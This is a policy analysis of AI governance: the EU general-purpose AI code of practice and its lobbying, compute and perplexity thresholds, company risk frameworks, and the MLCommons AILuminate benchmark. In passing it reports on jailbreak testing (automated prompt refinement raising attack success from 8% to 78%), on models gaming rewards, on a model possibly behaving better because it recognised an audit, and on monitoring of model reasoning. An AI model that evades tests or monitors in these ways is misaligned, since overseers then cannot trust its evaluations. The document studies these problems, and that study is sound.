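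There was also a good argument for keeping discrimination on the list. Recital 110 of the Act, which explains what the legislators meant by systemic risk, explicitly mentions harmful bias and discrimination. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, attributed the change to a narrow reading of the Act that requires a causal link between advanced capabilities and the risk. One could instead argue that employers trust a more capable model with more decisions, so its capabilities help spread any bias. The chairs had included discrimination in December under the same legal definition.

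The argument that other rules deal with discrimination better has weakened since March 2025, because legislators have postponed the Act's requirements for hiring tools. Existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, but an employer or a supplier of hiring tools may struggle to find the source of a bias inside somebody else's model. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Act's detailed disclosure rules for model providers do not explicitly mention bias, although a general duty to give suppliers the information they need may cover it.

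Large technology companies had long wanted to move responsibility from model developers to the businesses that use their models, and the result here suited them. The legal case for it was reasonable but not compelling, and the chairs had already written a credible alternative.

### What companies asked for and what they got

Companies cared even more about copyright than about the risk list. An anonymous participant from a non-profit said the companies' resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The table compares the main documented positions with the later texts.

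| Company position | What the code did next | Outcome for the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Microsoft wanted discrimination to be optional | The third draft made it optional; the final text requires signatories to consider it | Mostly successful |
| Google and Microsoft said copyright checks on other people's datasets would reverse the burden of proof | The third draft asked only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | Successful in the third draft |
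| Technology companies resisted external evaluation of their models | The final text kept it, except for models similar to ones already judged safe | Mostly unsuccessful |
| Meta wanted significant changes before it would sign | The chairs made several changes, and Meta still refused | Partly successful |

The result on copyright is less clear. Torchio and Goodger think the final text still shifts some of the burden of proof to providers, but they criticise it for covering little beyond material that providers collect by crawling the web. Its copyright measures may not cover data that users generate on a company's own platform, for example.

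External evaluation is the most important duty kept in the final text. Outside evaluators test new models with systemic risk and get free access to the most capable versions. A provider can avoid this if its model is similar to one already considered safe, but Torchio and Goodger expect few new flagship models to qualify, since companies want each release to be better than the last.

The code's third draft contained a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities, partly because the EU's whistleblower directive does not apply to providers with fewer than 50 employees. The chairs dropped that commitment from the final text, which refers to the directive and asks providers to promote a "healthy risk culture". Torchio and Goodger want the protections restored. There is no published lobby paper asking for their removal, so the change cannot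 be attributed to a company.

The drafts also contain changes that companies probably did not want. In the third draft, the chairs extended how long providers must keep records of serious incidents from 12 months to 36, after participants called the original period too short.

The second draft of the code removed a requirement that the safety reports sent to the AI Office match those a company used for its own decisions. Some respondents had called the requirement onerous and bad for internal decision-making. For example, legal departments might have required strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The objection is sensible even if it came from a company.

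These explanations are an advantage over JTC 21, where outsiders cannot see which alternatives a working group rejected. The chairs said what they had changed and often why, but they usually attributed requests to "stakeholders" or "respondents", so readers can judge the reasons given for a change but usually cannot tell who asked for it.

### The Commission's reply and the last four months

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the campaign groups' main accusation, telling Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could take part "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to accept because the chairs' own drafts list provider workshops among the main features of the process. The Commission could have made a better case by pointing to the leading role the Act gives providers.

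The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code and, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, pushed for a pause in implementing the Act. In February 2025, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the code, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". Civil society groups and eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to object to the weaker treatment of fundamental rights. These objections may be why the final text partly reversed the third draft, but the chairs' reasons are not public.

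Participants could comment on the third draft until 30 March. The chairs then worked on the final version in private, and the public saw nothing more until July. Experts from the working groups told Torchio and Goodger that the Commission had become much less transparent around the time of the third draft. Near the end of the process, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access. Gardhouse and colleagues repeat this concern, but Oueslati co-wrote both pieces, so the second is not independent confirmation.

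Torchio and Goodger nevertheless judged that the Commission had mostly managed the drafting skilfully and inclusively. That seems fair for the first six months, when anyone could compare the drafts. Between March and July, the chairs removed the whistleblower commitment, redefined manipulation and partly reinstated discrimination as a risk, and outsiders could not comment on these changes before they became final.

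### Who signed

The day after the code was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign it, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. Google and OpenAI later signed, but Meta, which had argued during the drafting that the code went beyond the AI Act, refused.

In September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the EU AI Act's copyright and transparency rules. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories and describe Meta as still publicly opposed to the code.

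The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU governments, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Signatories can therefore rely on it, but following it does not conclusively prove that they have obeyed the law. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. A company that does not sign has to show compliance by other means and may face closer scrutiny, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

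Meta refused to sign the code, so it has not committed to the code's list of four risks. It must still assess systemic risks as the Act defines them, and the AI Office could treat the code's list as a reasonable minimum. Meta would then have to explain why it left any of the four out of its own assessment.

The AI Office has had little time to test these rules. Its enforcement powers apply from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It also promised signatories a one-year grace period and more leniency when it considers fines. By late 2026, no enforcement case about a provider's list of systemic risks was publicly known.

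### Who interprets the code now

Now that the 13 experts have finished the code, the AI Office has the most influence over what it means. Signatories agreed to follow the Office's guidance when interpreting the code. If they are in doubt about the risk list, they must interpret it in good faith, in light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk.

The companies that signed have also set up a Signatory Taskforce to help them apply the code consistently. It could take up questions such as whether biased hiring decisions are "specific" to advanced capabilities. An informal answer could have a lot of influence, as it did in the boiler case, but here a regulator, the AI Office, chairs the group.

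Published guidance is easier for outsiders to check. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analysed how to interpret the commitment on who manages systemic risk inside a company, and included a detailed checklist. A similar report on the risk list could explain when discrimination counts as a systemic risk.

The code is harder to correct than to interpret. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seems to exempt providers, in some circumstances, from the Act's requirement to keep up-to-date information on the energy used in developing their models. The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman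 opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026) records that the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the code.

If the Commission is right, a faulty clause can stay in the code because the rest of the code is good enough. By contrast, the Commission can refuse to cite a harmonised standard or restrict the citation. The Commission could also give the code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, and the Ombudsman asked how the Commission would decide whether to do so.

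The next opportunity to change the list is a review of the code, due by 2027. Torchio and Goodger want the AI Office to use the review to strengthen the code's treatment of discrimination. They also want providers to share interim safety reports before releasing a model, because the AI Office may not receive the full report until the model is already on sale.

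## Compute, capability and perplexity thresholds for frontier models

The code's four compulsory risks apply only to models in the AI Act's strictest tier. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, although a provider may argue that its model is an exception. California and New York set the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26 operations (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

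A threshold like this defines "frontier" in practice because it determines whose models the law covers, even if developers disagree about what the term ought to mean. One practical advantage of counting training operations is that a company can estimate the total before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

### Counting the operations

A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a model is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

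Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 7.2 × 10^25, floating-point operations. That is more than seven times the EU's threshold but 28% below California's, so the model falls in the strict tier in Europe but is not a frontier model in California.

Design choices can change which thresholds a model crosses. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If this model used 50 billion parameters per token, the total would fall to 9 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds. The formula also covers only *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It omits *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which developers reward the model for good answers. If that stage took another 3 × 10^25 operations, the original model would reach 1.02 × 10^26 and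 become a frontier model in California, where the law also counts later training.

### What California's law covers

California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. Its most demanding requirements, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

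The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

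The words "single incident" could greatly narrow the definition. If swindlers used a model to take $1,000 from each of two million people, the losses would total $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were two million small incidents. The 100,000 unfair job rejections from the earlier example fall outside the definition altogether.

Companies took positions on both laws, but their known requests do not explain why the thresholds were set where they were. In 2023, Google asked the EU to regulate only the most capable models. A compute threshold roughly does that, but so would almost any other high threshold. In August 2025, OpenAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU code as compliant with the state's rules. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the next month and called its 10^26 threshold an acceptable starting point, but warned that it might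 not cover some powerful models.

The 10^26 figure was also older than SB 53. President Biden had used it in a 2023 executive order, and California legislators in SB 1047, a stricter bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed and Newsom vetoed in 2024. Whoever influenced the figure probably did so before SB 53 existed.

### Capable models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a post on measuring AI progress. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes in detail the post and a companion statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. Anthropic's warning came true with its own products. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far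 fewer.

Kaplan says better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than larger training runs. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without any run above 10^26.

The discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) records that the totals include reinforcement learning, but one commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the word "most" in the statement allows for Anthropic's largest models to have used more compute. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for each new frontier model, so Anthropic could legally release a highly capable model below the threshold without publishing one.

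Cigarette makers lowered their official tar figures by adding ventilation holes. AI developers have fallen below the compute threshold more respectably, by improving their methods, but the definition has similarly become a worse fit for the products it was meant to cover, although its wording has not changed.

According to 机器之心, Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. This would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the rules, so it is hard to explain the proposal as an attempt to avoid them. The threshold could also cover competitors that train with less compute, although the revenue test would still exempt small ones.

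### The Frontier Model Forum's definition

In July 2023, before either law took effect, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier ModelForum, which has its own definition of "frontier". Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The founding companies took charge of its charter, governance and funding, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*. It has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for trade associations, and describes itself as industry-supported and says it does not lobby.

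The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires applicants to show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. They must also have a record of work on safety, including public acknowledgement of the risks. A university or consumer group could meet the safety requirement but could hardly meet the development or deployment requirement.

At its launch, the Frontier Model Forum defined frontier models as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, that excluded every model already on sale. The current definition, in the Forum's *Our mission*, is much wider. It covers any general-purpose model that does better, on a range of ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities, than every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months.

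If the best year-old model scores 60 on a test and the best new one scores 90, another new model that scores 61 can qualify as a frontier model. This definition suits a membership rule, and the Forum adopted it to admit more companies. It would be awkward as a legal definition, because a model could lose its frontier status once a stronger one had been on the market for a year, even if the first model was still just as dangerous.

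The launch wording somewhat resembles later official texts. The UK government, preparing for its AI safety summit in autumn 2023, described frontier models as ones that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The final AI Act uses the same verbs to define high-impact capabilities. Unlike the launch wording, both definitions cover the best models already on the market, because they include "match". Officials may have started from the Forum's sentence, but the phrasing is also an obvious way to describe the leading models, so the similarity is weak evidence of influence without drafts that show the borrowing.

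SB 53 offers the Forum's reports a clearer route into law. It requires a large frontier developer to explain how its safety framework incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and the Forum publishes reports on its members' practices. The law does not name the Forum, but a company could cite a Forum report that it had helped to write to justify its testing.

### Levels that companies set for themselves

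SB 53 also requires each company it defines as a large developer to set its own thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how its members use capability thresholds. A company specifies in advance a capability that would be too dangerous without safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make a CBRN weapon. Its staff may first compare a new model with an older one they considered safe. If the result is inconclusive, they can test whether the model removes a specific obstacle, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills. The most demanding method simulates much of an attack and compares novices who have the model with novices who don't.

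Suppose 20% of novices complete a simulated procedure without the model and 30% complete it with the model. Under a voluntary framework, the developer judges whether this help is "significant". The developer can also affect the result through its choice of novices, the time it gives them and the effort its staff put into drawing out the model's abilities.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could introduce unprecedented ones. High models require safeguards before release, and Critical models also require them during development.

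That version replaced one from December 2023, which had four levels and treated persuasion as one of its main risk categories. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and said it would address it through other measures, such as restrictions on political campaigning. It also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly.

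This revision is easy to trace because one company wrote both versions. OpenAI did not need a vote to make the change, and no outside committee could require it to answer objections. It may have had good practical reasons, since a persuasive model is harder to test for severe harm than one that writes cyberattacks. But three months later the EU code kept manipulation on its compulsory list, so OpenAI, as a signatory, has to assess a risk it had dropped from its own main list.

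### Outside checks on a company's rating

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested two models that OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity. Its report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, found that both broke through a simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The network was well protected and contained no planted weakness. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so.

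Outsiders who examine a company from within depend more on its cooperation. The evaluation organisation METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it had to leave out, but readers cannot check how METR got from that evidence to its conclusions.

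Anthropic uses its own scale, AI Safety Levels (ASL). In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Mowshowitz agreed with the company's decision to release that model at ASL-3, but thought the process for assigning levels was breaking down and might get a later model's level wrong.

### What perplexity measures

Since November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have argued publicly about a different kind of threshold, based on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each token.

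If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the correct tokens in a four-token text, their product is 1/64, and the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. A better model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or *loss*, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Lower loss is better, so a limit on loss is a minimum that developers agree not to go below.

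Companies measure loss on text that the model has not seen in training. OpenAI uses its own code as this test text. Staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* said they valued the code for this purpose because they knew it was not publicly available. The code is therefore good for internal testing but inconvenient as a shared standard. A competitor cannot repeat the measurement without the code, and if OpenAI shared it, OpenAI would have to trust the competitor not to train on it.

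### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's loss figures since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued for perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. He accepted that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. He called for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, in a passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

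Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities mainly come from better prediction. A loss figure might therefore give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning, and it doesn't max out as quickly as ordinary benchmarks.

He did not set a first limit, but he expected further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The better model in the four-token example happens to fall in that range. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model had a loss of 0.732.

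OpenAI could reach a loss of 0.70 soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, the unreleased model's successors would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the older rate.

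OpenAI's leaders soon took up the wider idea. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that safeguards would have to be in place before each increase in capability.

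### A unit that favours one side

Davidmanheim noticed that the companies' figures are hard to compare because Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token.

Two models that predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12, can have different losses per token. If one company's software splits the sentence into 15 tokens, its model's loss is 0.80 per token. If the other's splits it into 20, its model's loss is 0.60. Under a rule that companies must stop when loss per token falls below 0.70, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue, although neither model is better.

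Several OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They were right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this distortion. Davidmanheim answered that a fair process shouldn't leave the other side to explain why a rule needs adjusting. Whoever writes the first draft in a standards committee has the same advantage, because others must argue for changes. Loss per token is a normal way to report such figures, and there is no sign that OpenAI chose it to burden Anthropic.

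Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, added that differences in training data make it difficult to compare companies by perplexity. He still considered the measure highly useful for tracking one company's progress, and complained that Anthropic had not named a concrete alternative.

### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December, twelve days after Pachocki's post, and included Anthropic's loss figures. He praised OpenAI's openness and agreed that loss was an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

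Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table uses figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's post. The index combines many benchmarks, and Anthropic calculates it with its own version of a scale created by the research group Epoch AI.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
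| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's figures show the same problem. Three successive Claude Sonnet models all had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also objected that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside. For example, it could change how training winds down or add a second training objective, then recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning. Customers would not notice, because they don't pay for pretraining loss. A company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy.

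The third objection was that a limit on pretraining alone would harm safety by encouraging companies to train smaller base models much harder with reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan offered some evidence that stronger base models are safer to build on. In automated audits of four Claude models that had gone through similar later training, the score for misaligned behaviour (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest.

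Four models from one company are weak evidence for that claim. Kaplan acknowledged that the largest was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because of the audit. OpenAI has the opposite concern, that as loss falls, models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepted this but expected monitoring models to improve as well. His first two objections are much stronger than the third.

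### Who would gain from each measure

A limit on perplexity would leave reinforcement learning unrestricted, which is how OpenAI made its large gains from GPT-4o to o3. Anthropic could also make gains this way, since it runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments. If the companies compared unadjusted loss per token, Anthropic would appear closer to the limit. But OpenAI's newest model is already close to the range that worries Pachocki, so a limit in that range could soon restrict its own proposer.

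Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including a capability index applied after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and the share of AI research done by AI. Anthropic had already published figures on that share in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

A limit based on the index would not obviously favour Anthropic. Its best unreleased model scored 186.3, its best released model 179.4, and OpenAI's released GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4. Of these three, a limit of 180 would stop only Anthropic's unreleased model. OpenAI's unreleased model has no published score, and Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public ones, which may exaggerate Anthropic's lead. Anthropic would gain a different kind of influence if its own version of the index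 became the standard, because it would have chosen the benchmarks and testing conditions.

Neither company proposed a measure that plainly exempts itself, and nobody has adopted either measure. Each found the most serious faults in the other's approach or its likely effects. This mutual criticism is useful, as the rivalry between IBM and Microsoft was, but it works only where the companies' interests differ. Both might be content with a limit that neither expected to reach for several years.

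Some researchers would prefer to restrict the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, which also requires defining what counts as that work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) require a definition that would still work if companies redescribed their projects to avoid it. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but it would also restrict safety research. They therefore allow some exclusions, but would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than miss one that speeds up progress.

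### A new body to set the thresholds

The same companies may soon have an organisation for settling these questions. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan to proceed without federal oversight and launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

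The template is FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers. FINRA writes rules for its own industry, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and must approve most of those rules. In a version without this government oversight, three companies whose AI models would be among the first to reach any limit could help decide what the limit measures and where it is set.

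## Evaluation terms at MLCommons and NIST

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are planning the new standards authority, already take part in an MLCommons group that writes safety tests for chatbots. MLCommons is a consortium that grew out of benchmarks for the speed of AI systems. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a chatbot thousands of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, counts the answers that break its rules, and grades the chatbot from Poor to Excellent.

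*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes v1.0, the first full version of the MLCommons benchmark. The benchmark is meant to give non-experts a single grade to help them decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. As with the tar test for cigarettes, the grade depends heavily on the method used to produce it.

### Who pays and who votes

MLCommons has more than 125 members and the same trade-association tax status as the Frontier Model Forum. The table gives the 2025 fees and voting rights from MLCommons' *Get Involved*. Members that pay a yearly fee also pay a one-time joining fee of the same amount.

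| Member | Yearly fee | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Company with at least 500 employees | $90,000 | Yes |
| Company with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | Yes |
| Academic | Free | Yes |
| Non-profit or government body with at least 500 employees | $90,000 | No |
| Non-profit or government body with 10 to 499 employees | $18,000 | No |
| Individual, or organisation with fewer than 10 employees | Free | No |

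A consumer group with 50 employees would pay $36,000 in its first year, the same as a software company of that size, but only the company would get a vote. The fees have gone up. An earlier MLCommons page, *Join Our Community*, lists $75,000 for large companies and $15,000 for small ones.

These votes apply to MLCommons' own elections, so they matter less for AILuminate than the table suggests. Anyone can join the AILuminate working group without becoming an MLCommons member, and the group made design decisions by consensus. One of its three chairs works for Google and the other two work for universities. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists participants from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, dozens of universities and a few non-profits.

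Time is a bigger obstacle than money for a small organisation. The group held four meetings a week while it was preparing a trial version, v0.5. A large developer can send a different engineer to each, but a charity with one technology specialist would struggle to follow them all.

Companies also sponsored the benchmark and could have their own systems included in the first published results in return. Ghosh and colleagues do not list the sponsors or the amounts paid. Systems from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already been chosen for testing because of public interest, so those four companies did not need to pay to be included. Sponsors could gain publicity from a published grade, but there is no evidence that sponsorship improved any company's grade.

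MLCommons also reports changes in its membership to the US antitrust authorities. The latest known filing was in January 2026, according to a Department of Justice notice. These filings limit antitrust damages and give outsiders a dated record of who has joined.

### Choosing the hazards

A small group of authors drew up the hazard categories over ten weeks, using comments from the working group's meetings. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) report that they also interviewed 12 civil society experts outside the working group and reviewed more than 25 existing lists of hazards. A category qualified if the harm was internationally recognised as illegal or posed an especially high risk to society or individuals.

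The trial version listed 13 categories and tested seven. Version 1.0 has 12 and tests them all. Election advice is now part of a broader category called "specialized advice". The other categories include violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, privacy, and indiscriminate weapons.

Some of these definitions are broader than those in the rules for frontier models. For example, AILuminate treats help with any fraud as a violation, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk could exclude small frauds. Companies in the working group therefore did not succeed in keeping every category narrow, if they tried to.

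AILuminate's most important omission is bias. A chatbot that recommends rejecting a qualified woman for a job could receive an Excellent grade, because AILuminate has no category for that harm. Large developers benefit from the omission, since bias is common and hard to remove, but there is also a technical reason for it. AILuminate evaluates each answer separately, so if a chatbot advises against hiring Maria, a tester can't tell from that answer alone whether it would have recommended Mario with the same qualifications.

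MLCommons supported a study of a workable alternative, which is to send pairs of prompts that differ only in gender and compare the answers. The study was still under way when v1.0 came out and covered only stereotypes about men and women in the United States, so MLCommons had a fair reason to wait. It still excludes bias from the safety benchmark, saying that bias takes repeated interactions to detect.

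Vidgen and colleagues published the trial version partly to collect criticism, but Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the process lacked a formal public comment period. Without a record of comments and replies, outsiders cannot check whether anyone asked for a bias category or how the group responded. Ghosh and colleagues also say that the rules reflect US cultural norms.

### What counts as a violating answer

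For most crimes, a chatbot may describe the crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. For example, it can explain how investigators caught a bank robber, but it can't help a user plan a robbery. But a character in a story may encourage an accomplice to rob a bank, as long as the chatbot does not encourage the user.

The rule for specialised advice covers medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, and requires a disclaimer but not a correct answer. For example, if a worker has three months to challenge her dismissal and asks what the deadline is, a response that gives the wrong deadline would still meet the rule if it included a disclaimer.

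| Answer | Correct? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Three months." | Yes | Violation |
| "A year, but check with a lawyer." | No | No violation |

The worker who gets the second answer might wait six months and lose her case. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this, listing inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark does not cover. Testing for disclaimers instead of accuracy makes the benchmark much easier to run, because almost anyone can spot a disclaimer, while judging whether advice is correct takes a doctor or a lawyer. It also suits developers, who can add a standard warning far more easily than they can make a model's advice reliable.

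AILuminate's results depend as much on the users it imitates as on the rules for judging answers. It imitates two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user. One asks directly for something harmful, and the other knows a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. It does not imitate an expert who keeps changing a prompt until it works.

In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the French company PRISM Eval used software to do such an expert's work. The success rate of its prompts rose from 8% to 78% within five rounds of improvement. A chatbot's grade therefore measures how it treats fairly unskilled users, who are probably the majority, and reveals little about how well it would resist a determined attacker.

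MLCommons has since released a draft benchmark for "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. It measures resilience as the change from a model's normal safety to its safety under attack. A less safe model could therefore score better, so buyers would need to see violation rates both with and without attacks. For example, if attacks raise one model's violation rate from 1% to 11% and another's from 15% to 20%, the second appears more resilient because its rate rises by only five percentage points, although it gives almost twice as many harmful answers under attack.

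### Grades that move without the model

To calculate a grade, MLCommons first works out the share of a system's answers that violate the rules. It then divides that share by the violation rate of a *reference system*:

relative score = system's violation rate ÷ reference's violation rate

MLCommons bases the reference on models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights. It takes the two that do best on the benchmark and uses the higher of their violation rates. A relative score between 0.5 and 1.5 is graded Good.

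Suppose a chatbot gives violating answers to 240 of the 12,000 prompts in the official test, a rate of 2%. The table shows its grade as other developers release better small models and the chatbot stays the same.

| Two best small models | Reference rate | Chatbot's rate | Relative score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% and 1.6% | 1.6% | 2% | 1.25 | Good |
| 0.2% and 1.2% | 1.2% | 2% | 1.67 | Fair |
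| 0.2% and 0.6% | 0.6% | 2% | 3.33 | Poor |

A single new release can lower another model's grade from Good to Fair. This gives developers a reason to keep improving, as Ghosh and colleagues intend. It also means that a company can lower its competitors' grades by publishing a very safe small model.

MLCommons says it requires companies that advertise a grade to state the benchmark's version and the date they looked up the grade, because the same grade may mean different things in different years. A careful buyer could use the date to find the reference used at the time, but most people who see "Good" in an advertisement will not.

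Only the top grade, Excellent, has a fixed threshold. A system earns it if at most 0.1% of its answers are violations, or 12 in 12,000, regardless of the reference's violation rate. No system had reached that level when v1.0 came out.

Vidgen and colleagues record that members of the working group put forward dozens of proposals for grading, which fell into three main types: fixed limits, a ranking of all the systems tested, and comparison with a reference. Fixed limits for every grade would have been easy to understand, but the group had little evidence for where to set them. A ranking would have penalised safe systems when others in the test were even safer. The group chose a fixed limit for the best grade and comparison with a reference for the others.

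It also wanted good scores to be "achievable" for developers. This is reasonable for a voluntary benchmark, since few companies would join a test that everyone failed, but it means that the grade partly reflects what the industry can currently manage. If every small model got worse, a chatbot with a 2% violation rate could rise to Very Good. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported MLCommons' warning that the grades are not an absolute measure of safety.

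### False alarms and equal weights

People cannot read 12,000 answers for every system, so a group of language models judges them. MLCommons keeps these models' identities and the official prompts secret because a developer who had them could build a filter that passed the test without making the chatbot much safer. The secrecy is justified, but it prevents outsiders from repeating an official test.

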